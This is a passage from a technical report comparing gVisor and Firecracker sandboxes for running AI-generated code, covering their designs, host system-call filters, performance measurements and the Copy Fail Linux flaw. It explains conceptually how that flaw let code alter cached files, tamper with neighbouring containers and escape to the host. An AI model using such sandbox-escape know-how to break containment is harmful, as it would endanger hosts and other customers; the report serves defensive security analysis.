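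Delivering a signal still takes time, so Systrap avoids it where it can. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) explains that programs on Intel and AMD processors usually make a system call with two instructions: a 5-byte one that loads the call's number and a 2-byte one that enters the kernel. Together they take up just enough space for a jump instruction. After Systrap has caught such a pair once, it can overwrite the pair with a jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly. The filter stays in place, so it still catches hostile code that avoids the jump and enters the kernel in the usual way. As of 2023, this shortcut was not available on ARM processors.

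The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization features. The script runs in the user mode of a virtual machine, and the Sentry acts as both that machine's operating system and its monitor. The processor passes system calls to the Sentry as it would to a guest kernel. But the virtual machine has no virtual disk or network card, and it does not boot Linux.

gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM for physical servers and Systrap for servers that are themselves virtual machines. Most cloud customers rent virtual machines, where KVM works only with nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another. Some clouds and processors do not support this, and it is slow where they do. gVisor's *Platform Portability* (2020) presents independence from nested virtualization as a central aim of the design. Firecracker cannot avoid the requirement, because it always needs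 KVM.

The choice of platform also affects security. With Systrap, the host's security depends on Linux's code for filters and signals, while with the KVM platform it depends on KVM. A flaw in one of these parts of Linux may therefore endanger some gVisor installations but not others.

### The Gofer and directfs

The Sentry needs files from the host, but its developers did not want to give it direct access to the host's file system. They put a separate process, the Gofer, between the two. Each container has its own Gofer, which runs outside the sandbox with somewhat more privilege than the Sentry.

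gVisor's 2023 announcement of a change to this arrangement explains where the Gofer came from. Inside Google, sandboxed programs needed files from remote storage systems, which require credentials. A hostile program might take over the Sentry and steal any credentials stored there, so Google gave them to the Gofer instead. The Sentry sent each request to the Gofer, which decided whether to carry it out.

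When Google released gVisor to the public, it kept the same design for files on the local disk. Local files need no credentials, and Linux can itself confine a process to part of the file tree, so communicating with the Gofer slowed every file operation for little benefit.

In 2023 the developers therefore made a new mode, directfs, the default. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer builds a file tree that contains only the container's files and gives the Sentry file descriptors for the top of that tree. The Sentry can then open and read files in that tree by itself. Its own view of the host's file system is an empty directory, so it has no other starting point. The host's rules also stop it from following symbolic links (files that point to another location) and from opening files in `/proc`.

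Before directfs, the host blocked the Sentry from opening any file. Now the system-call filter has to allow `openat`, the call that opens files, and the Sentry needs privileges that let it bypass ordinary file permissions. The developers acknowledge that gVisor now depends less on system-call filters and more on Linux's file-system isolation. If an attacker takes over the Sentry, a flaw in that isolation could expose the host's files.

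gVisor's documentation has not fully caught up. Its overview still states that the Sentry cannot open files directly, and its security model lists the same restriction as a general principle, although a more detailed passage makes an exception for directfs. Since directfs is on by default, the strict version applies only to operators who turn it off. gVisor's *Filesystem* confirms that doing so gives the Sentry a stricter filter and fewer privileges, but makes file access slower.

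For files that never change, operators can also pack a container's base image, with Python and its libraries, into a single file in a read-only format called EROFS. The Sentry maps this file into its memory and reads the folders and file names itself, without host system calls. gVisor can keep any changes in memory. The host then handles one large file, much as it handles a Firecracker disk, and doesn't process the names and links inside it. If the sandbox needs no other host files, gVisor can run without a Gofer.

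The uploaded spreadsheet would still come from a shared folder. By default, the Sentry keeps checking whether other programs have changed the files in such a folder. An operator can turn these checks off to speed up access, but if another program then changes a file, the script may read old data or corrupt the file.

### The network stack

gVisor applies the same approach to the network. When a script opens a connection, code in the Sentry creates the socket, follows the TCP protocol and builds the packets. The Sentry then writes finished packets to a virtual Ethernet device on the host. A script that misuses socket options therefore attacks gVisor's network code, written in Go, and cannot reach the corresponding code in Linux. The host still has to forward the packets.

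Some applications need faster networking than this allows. For these, operators can set a flag that lets the sandbox use the host's network stack instead. gVisor's developers warned in their first article on security, in 2019, that an attack through this path could compromise the host directly.

gVisor does not decide which addresses a script may contact. As with Firecracker, the operator has to restrict egress outside the sandbox, in this case through the container's network policy.

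### What the Sentry may ask of the host

The Sentry needs only a limited set of host calls. At startup, it installs a seccomp filter in the host kernel to enforce that limit.

The filter also checks arguments, because some system calls do many different things. For example, it accepts only three of the commands for `fcntl`, a call that reads or changes the settings of an open file (Perot, 2024, *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*). A hijacked Sentry could therefore do less with `fcntl` than a list of allowed calls would suggest.

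In 2019 the Sentry needed 53 host system calls, or 68 with networking. In 2026 Andronchik and Lokhmakov read the filter from a running sandbox and found that it allowed 84 calls on each of the Sentry's 30 threads. Directfs probably accounts for part of the increase, because it opens files and creates folders with calls that the 2019 filter prohibited. Firecracker's filter allowed 55 calls in the same study.

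The figure of 84 applies to the default configuration. gVisor's *package config* (2025), the source code that defines the filter, builds different rules depending on whether the operator allows host networking, graphics processors, Google's TPU chips or access to the host's file system. The default count may therefore not apply when an agent has a graphics processor. The code can also produce warnings about the chosen options.

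This filter also works for unpredictable code because it confines the Sentry, and the Sentry's developers know what it needs. The same rules therefore work for a spreadsheet script and a database.

### Rules for the Sentry's code

A second kernel can have flaws of its own. gVisor's developers try to prevent the most dangerous kind, memory errors, by writing gVisor in Go, which checks memory accesses and manages memory automatically. Like Rust, Go prevents many of the errors that attackers exploit in C, the language of the Linux kernel.

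Go has ways around these protections, so the project restricts them:

- Code that uses Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses the memory checks, may appear only in files whose names end in `unsafe.go`. Reviewers know where to look for it.
- The Sentry may not use CGo, which lets Go programs call code written in C.
- The core of the Sentry may generally not use outside libraries.

The ban on CGo seems to have exceptions. The filter's source code has a setting for builds with CGo enabled, next to one for a plug-in network stack. C code in such a build would not have Go's protections.

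Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as a permission check that returns the wrong result. To find further problems, the developers continuously fuzz the Sentry, feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and examine crashes from production. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ranked gVisor first for public fuzzing among the five products they compared. The three microVM products, including E2B, all ran on monitors without continuous public fuzzing. These comparisons reflect public testing effort but do not measure how many flaws remain, and a company may also test its software privately.

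### The trade against a virtual machine

A gVisor sandbox has no guest kernel image for the operator to build, boot and patch. Its kernel still needs updates, but these come with gVisor itself. The sandbox also has no emulated disk or network controller, so gVisor lacks the kind of device code in which Firecracker's recent flaws appeared.

gVisor also handles memory more flexibly than a microVM, which starts with a fixed amount and needs a device such as Firecracker's balloon to return unused memory to the host. gVisor's *Resource Model* describes a sandbox whose memory use grows and shrinks with that of the program inside it. If the spreadsheet script loads a large table and later releases it, the Sentry returns that memory to the host. The sandbox has no fixed number of processors either. When all its threads are idle, the Sentry stops its timers and uses almost no processor time, which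 suits an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model's reply.

gVisor can also save memory on files. A guest kernel keeps its own cache of file data, so ten virtual machines that read the same library may hold ten copies of it. gVisor leaves much of this caching to the host, and ten sandboxes can share one copy. The disadvantage is that a guest kernel can answer repeated reads from its own cache without leaving the virtual machine, while the Sentry more often has to ask the host.

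gVisor's Sentry keeps the application's memory in an in-memory file, which Linux counts as shared memory. A monitoring tool that measures only ordinary process memory will therefore show a low figure for a sandbox whose script is using several gigabytes.

System calls have more overhead in gVisor than in a virtual machine. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles a script's calls without involving the host, while gVisor sends each call to the Sentry, which may then make several host calls, most often `futex`. A script that spends its time on calculations rarely needs the Sentry and runs at close to normal speed. Installing a package with thousands of small files slows down much more, because every file takes several calls.

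gVisor also gives up full compatibility with Linux. In 2019 the Sentry supported 237 of about 350 Linux system calls. Support has grown since then, but there are still gaps. `vmsplice`, which moves data from a program's memory into a pipe, still returns an error according to gVisor's compatibility table. In gVisor's *Applications*, the developers accept that there will always be missing features and bugs, and write that the only real way to find out whether a program works is to try it.

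Testing programs one at a time is impractical for a platform that runs AI-generated code. The Chinese technology company Tencent uses gVisor as its default sandbox for training agents through reinforcement learning. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports more than 74,000 compatibility tests that compared the same work under `runsc` and `runc`. gVisor caused problems in about 1.7% of the test cases, and the engineers write that they investigated and resolved them.

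A rate of 1.7% is low for someone who runs a few known programs, but it matters in training. If a correct program fails because the sandbox lacks a feature, the training system may record the failure as the model's mistake and train the model to avoid code that works. Tencent's engineers could fix the problems they found, which is encouraging, but the result applies to Tencent's own workloads. Agents on another platform may use different parts of Linux.

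Compatibility improved further in September 2026, when gVisor gained support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. The developers had to add several major kernel interfaces to support it, and they demonstrated a complete graphical desktop running in a sandbox. gVisor's list of applications known to work also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

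### Is a hardware boundary stronger?

Many security specialists rank virtual machines above gVisor. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxed runtimes such as gVisor, and then virtual machines, as providing "progressively stronger isolation" than ordinary containers. gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation", but objects to their cost.

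One of the two main arguments critics make against gVisor is that it has no hardware boundary between an attacker and the host's system calls. An attacker who takes over the Sentry is running code in an ordinary host process and can make any system call the filter allows. In a microVM, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still cannot make host system calls, because the hardware boundary remains.

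The other argument concerns the size of the Sentry, which contains its own versions of Linux's memory management, file systems, network stack and process management. Hostile code can reach all of them through system calls. Edera, which sells a competing product based on virtualization, argues that a kernel in user space has inherent limitations, but it also lists reduced exposure of the host kernel and the ability to run without special hardware among gVisor's benefits.

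gVisor's developers reply that the security of a virtual machine depends on the code behind the hardware boundary. A virtual machine needs an interrupt controller, for example, and the host kernel often emulates it. Such code can be more complicated than a simple system call, and a flaw there is just as dangerous. Monitors also often run without a sandbox of their own, so a flaw in one may give an attacker wide access to the host. The developers compare virtualization hardware to a car's unibody, the single shell that forms its frame, which does not make a car safe by itself.

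This reply is strongest against conventional virtual machines. QEMU has a lot of device code, and an operator may run it with few restrictions. Firecracker was designed to address the same criticism, with few devices, a system-call filter and the jailer. It still depends on KVM, so the argument about code in the host kernel also applies to it.

The table compares gVisor and Firecracker by the number of flaws an attacker needs. The comparison is for gVisor on Systrap and for an attacker who already controls the guest kernel in Firecracker. Firecracker was designed on the assumption that an attacker has that control. The counts of allowed calls come from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

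| Route to the host | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Through the sandbox's own software | A flaw in the Sentry, then a flaw in the host that the 84 allowed calls can reach | A flaw in the device code, then a flaw in the host that the 55 allowed calls can reach |
| Directly through the host kernel | A flaw in the code that handles traps, signals or page faults | A flaw in KVM |

Some attacks on gVisor and Firecracker require two flaws, while others require only one. gVisor's introduction states that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which is a fair description of attacks through system calls. But gVisor's security model also mentions POPSS, a processor-related flaw that an attacker could exploit just by running code, without any particular system call. The same flaw affected Xen, which runs virtual machines, so hardware virtualization did not prevent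 it either.

The table also helps with the argument about size. gVisor's introduction compares the Sentry with Linux running as a guest kernel and points out that Go removes the largest class of flaws found in Linux. But Firecracker does not rely on its guest kernel to protect the host, so it is fairer to compare the Sentry with Firecracker's device code, which is also written in a memory-safe language and is much smaller. The critics are right that the Sentry gives attackers more code to search, but exploiting a flaw in it only gets them into a process with restricted access to the host.

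gVisor's KVM platform shows why the use of virtualization hardware says little by itself. The script runs in a virtual machine, but the Sentry still makes host system calls to do its work. An attacker who takes it over can use those calls, whatever hardware separates the script from the Sentry. This supports the developers' claim that hardware alone does not determine security. It also means that switching gVisor to KVM does not turn it into the equivalent of a Firecracker microVM.

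Abudraham and colleagues tested another part of the dispute, whether a hardware boundary hides one customer's activity from another. Their attack uses the host's page cache. If two sandboxes read from the same file on the host, the first read loads the data into memory, which makes the next read faster. An attacker can therefore time a read to find out whether another sandbox has recently used that part of the file. The attack requires no special privileges or software flaw.

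The researchers tested Docker, gVisor on both Systrap and KVM, and several kinds of virtual machine, including Firecracker. The timing difference persisted wherever the sandboxes shared files that the host could cache, even across a virtual machine's boundary. It became much weaker or disappeared when the virtual machines bypassed the host's cache or had their own storage devices. In a demonstration with WordPress, a program for running websites, the researchers used the timing of reads in the site's database files to tell apart several user and administrator actions.

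For this kind of leak, the storage configuration matters more than the choice between gVisor and a virtual machine. The attacker can tell, at a coarse level, that a neighbour used certain data, but the attack does not reveal the data itself or give control of the host. It is evidence that a hardware boundary does not provide complete isolation, but it does not show whether gVisor or a virtual machine is harder to escape.

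Operators can also combine the two designs by running gVisor inside a virtual machine, and Systrap is well suited to this. An attacker who escapes from gVisor then controls the virtual machine's kernel but still has to break out of the virtual machine. If several customers' sandboxes share a virtual machine, though, only gVisor separates those customers from each other, while the hardware boundary protects the physical host and the customers elsewhere on it.

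## Speed, memory and host exposure measured

The argument over hardware boundaries depends partly on how much of the host each design uses and how much time and memory it takes, all of which researchers can measure. Much of the published data comes from 2019 and 2020, and both systems have changed considerably since then.

### Host kernel code

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured how much of the host kernel each design uses by recording which lines of Linux source code ran while a sandbox was working. They used a ten-core Intel server with 64 GB of memory, Linux 5.4.13, Firecracker 0.19.1 and a January 2020 release of gVisor on the KVM platform. The four workloads calculated prime numbers, sent data over a network, allocated memory and wrote files, for ten minutes each. For comparison, they ran the same workloads in an ordinary container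 and directly on the host.

| Setup | Host kernel lines that ran at least once | Share of the kernel's 806,318 lines |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Ordinary container | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.3% |

Firecracker ran 23% more host kernel code than the programs without a sandbox, and gVisor ran 44% more, although both are designed to keep programs away from that kernel. KVM accounts for some of the increase. In the prime-number test, Firecracker used about 6,100 lines of KVM's processor-specific code and gVisor about 3,500, while the container used almost none.

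The comparison between gVisor and Firecracker is not entirely even. The researchers started gVisor and the container through Docker, which gave both a software network bridge and a layered file system, but they ran Firecracker without Docker. Some of the code that gVisor shared with the container therefore comes from Docker's setup rather than gVisor's design.

The sandboxes also differed in how often they ran the same host kernel code. In the memory test, the container called the host kernel's memory-mapping function more than a million times. gVisor called it 5,382 times, because the Sentry requests memory from the host in 16 MB pieces and divides it up itself. Firecracker called it 3,741 times, because its guest kernel manages memory that the host has already supplied.

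None of these counts measures how much code an attacker could exploit. The programs without a sandbox ran the fewest lines, but a hostile program without one could make any of Linux's 350 or so system calls and reach code that the benchmarks never ran. Inside gVisor or Firecracker, it could not make those calls to the host directly. Code is also harder to attack when the attacker cannot choose its inputs. For example, a request for 16 MB of memory runs the host's memory code, but the Sentry chooses the arguments.

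KVM is an exception. Firecracker used KVM code that gVisor did not, and most of it emulates processor behaviour for the guest. A hostile guest can choose what this code emulates, so the extra lines are part of Firecracker's attack surface. Anjali and colleagues consider code coverage under small benchmarks only a hint about security.

### Calls that reach the host

In a more recent test, from May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the different system calls that each of five sandbox products made to the host. They used one server with a six-core AMD processor, 64 GB of memory and Linux 6.8. They ran a trivial command and then a Python script that loads the pandas and NumPy data libraries, 100 times each.

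E2B's Firecracker process made 13 different host calls in each test. gVisor made 33 with the trivial command and 41 with the Python script. Daytona, a product that runs ordinary containers, made 57 and 62. The guest's activity had little effect on which calls Firecracker made, because the guest kernel turns all file access into reads and writes of disk blocks. gVisor's calls depend more on the program, so unusual code has more ways to influence the Sentry's calls to the host.

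The total number of calls differed far more, at 1.3 million for gVisor and about 17,000 for Firecracker in the Python test. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against treating that gap as a security finding. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the script's own calls, so a trace on the host does not record them.

The same study tried 28 ways of reading information about the host from inside the sandbox. E2B revealed nothing. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware model, and Daytona revealed ten items, including disk serial numbers. The hardware model can identify the cloud provider, but it does not give an attacker control.

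gVisor did better than E2B in a test of 14 kernel features that attackers have exploited in the past. Five were reachable in gVisor, seven in E2B and eleven in Daytona. In E2B, however, a system call reaches only the guest kernel, so a reachable feature there does not expose the host as it would in a container. Daytona's result is also worse than an ordinary Docker container's would probably be, because Daytona turns off Docker's default system-call filter.

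### Interference between neighbours

In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, Anjali and Swift (2025) studied how locks in the host kernel contribute to the noisy neighbour problem. A lock lets one process change a piece of kernel data while others wait, so two sandboxes that use the same lock can delay each other. The researchers ran two copies of each workload on a 20-core Intel server with 192 GB of memory and Linux 6.1, using Firecracker 1.10.1 and a November 2023 release of gVisor on KVM.

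For image processing, two ordinary containers shared an average of 4.33 locks, while two gVisor sandboxes or two Firecracker microVMs shared 0.67. For video conversion, the averages were 15 for containers, 8 for gVisor and 3.66 for Firecracker. In a test that created 50,000 files, containers shared 15.67 locks and microVMs shared 1.67. gVisor could not run that test, which requires turning off a memory-protection feature.

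Anjali and Swift also timed a program that repeatedly allocated and released memory while up to seven neighbours did the same. In gVisor, the program slowed down as neighbours joined, because gVisor's flexible memory use keeps sending programs back to the host's memory allocator, where they compete. In Firecracker, the program was slow at first, while the guest obtained its memory from the host, but after that the neighbours had no effect.

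### What system calls and files cost in gVisor

gVisor's critics expect its system calls to be slow, and Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, confirmed it. They used a server with two eight-core Intel processors, 128 GB of memory and Linux 4.4. To separate the causes of the delay, they built three versions of the call that returns the current time. The Sentry answered the first by itself, asked the host kernel in the second, and asked the Gofer in the third.

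| Who answers the call | gVisor on KVM | gVisor on ptrace |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry alone | 0.63 µs | 9.23 µs |
| Sentry and host kernel | 5.96 µs | 9.71 µs |
| Sentry and Gofer | 45.5 µs | 51.1 µs |

The same call took 0.29 µs in an ordinary container. On KVM, intercepting the call therefore took little time compared with going outside the sandbox to answer it.

File access followed the same pattern. Opening and closing a file took 2.40 µs in a container, 28.4 µs in gVisor when the file was in the Sentry's own memory, and 518 µs when the Sentry had to go through the Gofer. The Gofer time is 216 times the container's and includes no disk access, because the host's file was also kept in memory.

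These are extreme cases, because the test only opened and closed one file. When Young and colleagues loaded nine common Python libraries from host files, gVisor was usually two to four times slower than the container. Loading them from the Sentry's memory instead took 40% to 70% less time, and gVisor was sometimes faster than the container.

Systrap and directfs have since replaced the slowest parts of this design. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) describes a further change, an in-memory layer over the container's main file system that lets a script create and change files there without involving the host. The 518 µs result was therefore measured on a path that a current installation mostly avoids, but the 28.4 µs result for a file in memory can't be discounted for the same reason.

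gVisor takes time to intercept each system call. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021), gVisor's account of its use at the Chinese company Ant, puts the overhead at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. This matters little for a call that already takes several microseconds, such as one that creates a process. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the overhead most affects programs that do little except make system calls, such as fast data stores.

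Both designs had weak networking in 2020, gVisor mainly in throughput and Firecracker in latency. On a 10 Gbps connection, Anjali and colleagues measured only 0.8 Gbps from one gVisor sandbox, or 3.0 Gbps when it used the host's network stack. Firecracker matched the host's throughput, but a small message took 371 µs to reach another machine and return, compared with 319 µs from gVisor and 146 µs from the host, because Firecracker's traffic passed through two kernels. gVisor's lower throughput would slow an agent that downloads large datasets, but the extra latency would be too small for someone waiting for a language model's reply to notice.

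### Firecracker and other virtual machine monitors

Agache and colleagues compared Firecracker 0.20.0 with QEMU 4.2.0 and with Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor that shares much of Firecracker's code. They used a server with 48 processor cores, 384 GB of memory and four fast solid-state drives. In the boot test, they gave each virtual machine one virtual processor and 256 MB of memory, and measured the time until the guest kernel started its first program.

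Cloud Hypervisor and preconfigured Firecracker booted about twice as fast as QEMU. With configuration time included, Firecracker was slower than Cloud Hypervisor but faster than QEMU. When 50 machines booted at once, 99% of the preconfigured Firecracker microVMs were ready within 146 ms, compared with 158 ms for Cloud Hypervisor. Adding a network card increased boot time by about 20 ms for both.

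Firecracker's memory overhead was about 3 MB per machine and Cloud Hypervisor's about 13 MB, both far below QEMU's. Unlike Firecracker's 3 MB, the 15 MB that gVisor's engineers gave as their design target in 2018 includes the sandbox's kernel, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Firecracker performed worst on disk access. The drives could deliver more than 340,000 small random reads a second, but a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 because the monitor handled requests one at a time. QEMU nearly matched the drives' full speed with larger blocks. Firecracker's writes looked very fast, but only because it did not wait for data to reach the disk, so a power failure could have destroyed data that Firecracker had reported as saved. That risk is acceptable for a sandbox that lasts five minutes, but less acceptable for one that a user expects to resume next week.

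Agache and colleagues expected to fix both problems. Firecracker's device code has since changed, notably with the PCI option, so operators should repeat the disk test on a current version before relying on these figures.

### Starting a sandbox and loading its packages

In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) measured start times on newer versions while testing their own operating system. The median cold start took 1,055 ms with Firecracker 1.12.0 and 161 ms with a May 2025 release of gVisor. Restoring Firecracker from a snapshot took 69 ms.

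The cold-start time is more than eight times Firecracker's 125 ms target, but most of that gap could come from using a standard guest kernel instead of the tuned one. In practice, gVisor starts faster than a cold-started microVM but slower than one restored from a snapshot.

Neither figure includes the time to install and import the packages a script needs, which can be much longer than the time to start the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 1,535 data-science scripts from sources that included language models, agents and public notebooks. Each script ran in a new gVisor sandbox with 8 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, on a 96-core AMD server. Sandboxes that had to install every package took an average of 17 seconds to get ready. With the packages already on disk, the average fell to 4.9 seconds, most of it spent importing them into Python.

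The researchers then built 33 snapshots, each with a different set of packages already in memory, and chose the best match for every script. The average fell to 0.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot of *S* megabytes took approximately

*T* = 0.32 + 0.0031*S* seconds,

so a 32 MB snapshot was ready in about 0.42 seconds. Any package missing from the snapshot added its own loading time. This is why one enormous snapshot would not work well: every script would have to wait for packages it never used.

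Faster starts helped agents much less when their code took long to run. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded Claude Haiku 5.5 working on 1,084 data-analysis tasks and replayed its code in their system and in the benchmarks' own environments. Total preparation time fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14, but total running time fell only from 4.40 hours to 3.35. The study did not test Firecracker, though the same method should work with Firecracker snapshots.

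### A calculation and a package installation

Two jobs show when these differences matter. One calculates prime numbers for 60 seconds. The other opens and closes 10,000 small files, which is part of what a package installer does.

Anjali and colleagues found that calculation ran at about the same speed in every sandbox they tested. gVisor on KVM adds 0.34 µs to each simple system call compared with a container, based on figures from Young and colleagues. A one-minute job that makes 10,000 of these calls would therefore take 3.4 ms longer.

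The file totals for gVisor and the container are the measured time per file multiplied by 10,000. Young and colleagues did not test Firecracker, so its entry is an estimate based on their result for a program without a sandbox, 2.04 µs. The estimate is reasonable because Firecracker's guest kernel handles the system calls itself. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents Edera's competing product, also found Firecracker faster than Docker and gVisor at three common system calls.

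| Sandbox | Calculation | Opening and closing 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 60 s | 0.02 s |
| Firecracker, files in the guest's cache | 60 s | about 0.02 s (estimate) |
| gVisor, files in the Sentry's memory | 60 s | 0.28 s |
| gVisor, host files through the Gofer | 60 s | 5.2 s |

If Firecracker had to fetch each file from disk with a separate small read, the 2020 limit of 13,000 reads a second would add at least 0.8 seconds. With directfs, gVisor's total for host files should fall between its two rows, because the Sentry still makes host calls but no longer waits for the Gofer. A real installer also creates, writes and renames files, so its total would be higher in every row. It must also download and unpack the packages, which makes the relative difference smaller.

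The file test should decide a choice based on speed, because Firecracker and gVisor tie on calculation and snapshots can hide most of the start time. A platform whose agents install packages or compile software in most sessions has good reason to prefer Firecracker, provided its servers support KVM.

But the platform should first try to avoid the installations. Sivaraman and colleagues saved about 12 seconds per script by having packages ready on disk, without changing the sandbox. That is more than twice the largest gap in the table. Some installations will remain, since the agent imported new packages after its first step in 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions they examined.

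Once most packages are installed, speed is little reason to choose one design over the other. Of the two, only gVisor runs on servers without KVM. Where both can run and the customers are strangers, the measurements of host calls and shared locks favour Firecracker.

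## Copy Fail: one kernel flaw against three kinds of sandbox

On April 29, 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw. It let an ordinary program become root on most Linux systems and let code in one container tamper with other containers on the same host. Operators of ordinary containers, Firecracker microVMs and gVisor sandboxes all had to work out within days whether their customers were at risk. Copy Fail therefore allows a more direct comparison of the three than counts of host calls and kernel lines, which only hint at how a sandbox would withstand a real flaw.

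### What the flaw allowed

Programs usually read files from the page cache, the kernel's copy of recent file data in memory. *Copy Fail*, Theori's technical account (Im, 2026), explains that a program could change the cached copy of any file it had permission to read, four bytes at a time. The attacker chose the file, the position and the new bytes. The kernel also runs programs from the page cache, so an attacker who altered a program that runs with root privileges could take over the system.

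The flaw is in AF_ALG, an interface through which ordinary programs ask the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data. It arose from three changes to the kernel's encryption code, in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each reasonable by itself. After the last one, which was meant to speed up the interface, the kernel could end up using a cached file as scratch space. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, suggests that reviewers missed the problem because they examined this code for cryptographic weaknesses and did not check where its memory came from.

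Exploiting Copy Fail, unlike Dirty Cow, doesn't require a race between threads, so it works reliably. Theori ran the same 732-byte script on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16, and gained root access on all four.

The flaw entered Linux with version 4.14 in 2017. The kernel developer Eric Biggers explains in *CVE-2026-31431* that the public exploit failed on the long-term 6.1 kernel because in 2025 developers had, apparently by accident, removed a feature the exploit needs. AWS still listed its own 6.1 kernels as affected and released updates for them.

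The altered data never reaches the disk, and it disappears when the kernel drops that part of the cache or the machine restarts. According to copy.fail, Theori's website for the flaw, a checksum tool running on the machine would probably detect the change while it lasts, because the tool reads the same cache. A scan of the disk from outside would find nothing wrong. Im writes, less precisely, that tools that compare file checksums will miss the change.

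### How a change in one container reaches another

Linux namespaces do not divide the page cache. Containers built from different images can still share files, because the host stores each image layer only once. If two customers build different images on the same Python base image, their containers read the same Python files from the same memory.

This is normally safe because when a container writes to a shared file, Linux first makes a private copy for that container. Copy Fail bypassed this step, so the change appeared in every container that used the file. The timing attack by Abudraham and colleagues relied on the same sharing, but only revealed which data a neighbour had used.

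In a second article, from May 19, Im demonstrated the consequences on Kubernetes. An attacker in one container altered a Python library, and an unrelated container on the same machine then loaded the altered version. In another demonstration, the attacker escaped from a container and gained control of the host, a server in AWS's Kubernetes service.

### Discovery, disclosure and recorded attacks

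Theori (2026) said in a press release that its AI tool, Xint Code, had found the flaw in one hour. Im's account gives a larger role to Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher who had already studied this interface and suspected that cached files could reach the encryption code in an unsafe way. The team put that observation in the tool's prompt and told it to examine the kernel's encryption code. The scan took about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as its most serious finding. The one-hour figure therefore excludes the research that guided the scan, although the tool did find the flaw among all the encryption code that programs could reach.

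Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on March 23, and developers added a fix to the main version of Linux on April 1. Distributions then had four weeks to ship it before Theori published its exploit. copy.fail states that the major ones had shipped it by then, but Docker (2026) reports that most had no fix ready on the day of disclosure and that Ubuntu still had no kernel patch on May 27.

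Others quickly copied the exploit. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) reported 91 public exploits and the first reports of attacks by April 30. A month later, Rice's *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (2026) counted more than 300 code repositories. Over 85% of the exploits that Rice's company, VulnCheck, reviewed were copies or had only cosmetic changes, so the count reflects publicity more than new methods of attack.

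There is little evidence of real attacks. On May 1, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. SecurityWeek reported that federal agencies had two weeks to patch and that CISA gave no details of the attacks. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail vulnerability enables Linux root privilege escalation* (2026) describes only limited activity, mostly people testing the published exploit.

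### Ordinary containers

A container's system calls go straight to the host kernel, so on an unpatched host, only the system-call filter could stop the attack. Docker's default filter allowed programs to open AF_ALG sockets, which left containers with Docker's standard protections exposed. The attack needed no special privileges inside the container.

Docker's attempt to block the attack shows how hard it is to fix a kernel flaw from outside the kernel. Version 29.4.2 changed the seccomp filter to reject AF_ALG sockets. But programs can also open these sockets through `socketcall`, an older Linux system call whose arguments sit in the program's memory, where the filter cannot read them. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` completely, which cut off networking for many 32-bit programs.

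Version 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and moved the main restriction to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that can check a socket when the kernel creates it. They catch both routes, but only on hosts where the operator has turned them on, and Docker calls the kernel patch "the real fix".

Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) gives a rare account of the same problem at a company that runs AI-generated code. Daytona was already moving its servers to a newer kernel, but some still ran an affected version. Its engineers confirmed that sandboxed code could exploit the flaw and, on servers shared by several customers, alter cached files that other customers' sandboxes used. They patched the remaining servers or blocked the faulty kernel module within 12 hours of the disclosure. In the meantime, Daytona stopped accepting new customers so that nobody could open an account to attack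 the others. It also replaced the credentials on its servers.

Daytona runs without Docker's default filter, but that made no difference here because the filter would have let the attack through. The company saw no escape to the host in its tests and found no sign of an attack in its logs, but neither finding is very reassuring. Im later demonstrated an attack that reached the host of an ordinary Kubernetes container, though Daytona uses a different container runtime, Sysbox. The flaw also bypasses the normal way of writing to files, so an attack might leave little trace in the logs.

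### Firecracker microVMs

In a Firecracker microVM, the script's request goes to the guest kernel. If that kernel has the flaw, the script can alter the guest's page cache and become root in the guest, but it can't reach cached files on the host or in other microVMs.

E2B responded one day after the disclosure with *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (Srnka, 2026), which gives two reasons. Each E2B sandbox has its own kernel and page cache, so an attacker would also need to escape Firecracker. E2B builds its own guest kernels and has never included the AF_ALG feature that contains the flaw, because agents do not need it.

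The first reason follows from Firecracker's design and would apply to any platform that gives each customer a microVM. The second is specific to E2B, and customers can check it by running a public script inside a sandbox. According to the University of Toronto, the script tests whether a system meets the conditions for the attack without changing anything. The boundary around the sandbox is harder to check from inside. Srnka cites Bugcrowd in support, but Bugcrowd also reasons from the design and reports no test of E2B.

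Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found that E2B's guest kernel still offered other features that attackers have exploited in the past, even though the company says it builds minimal kernels.

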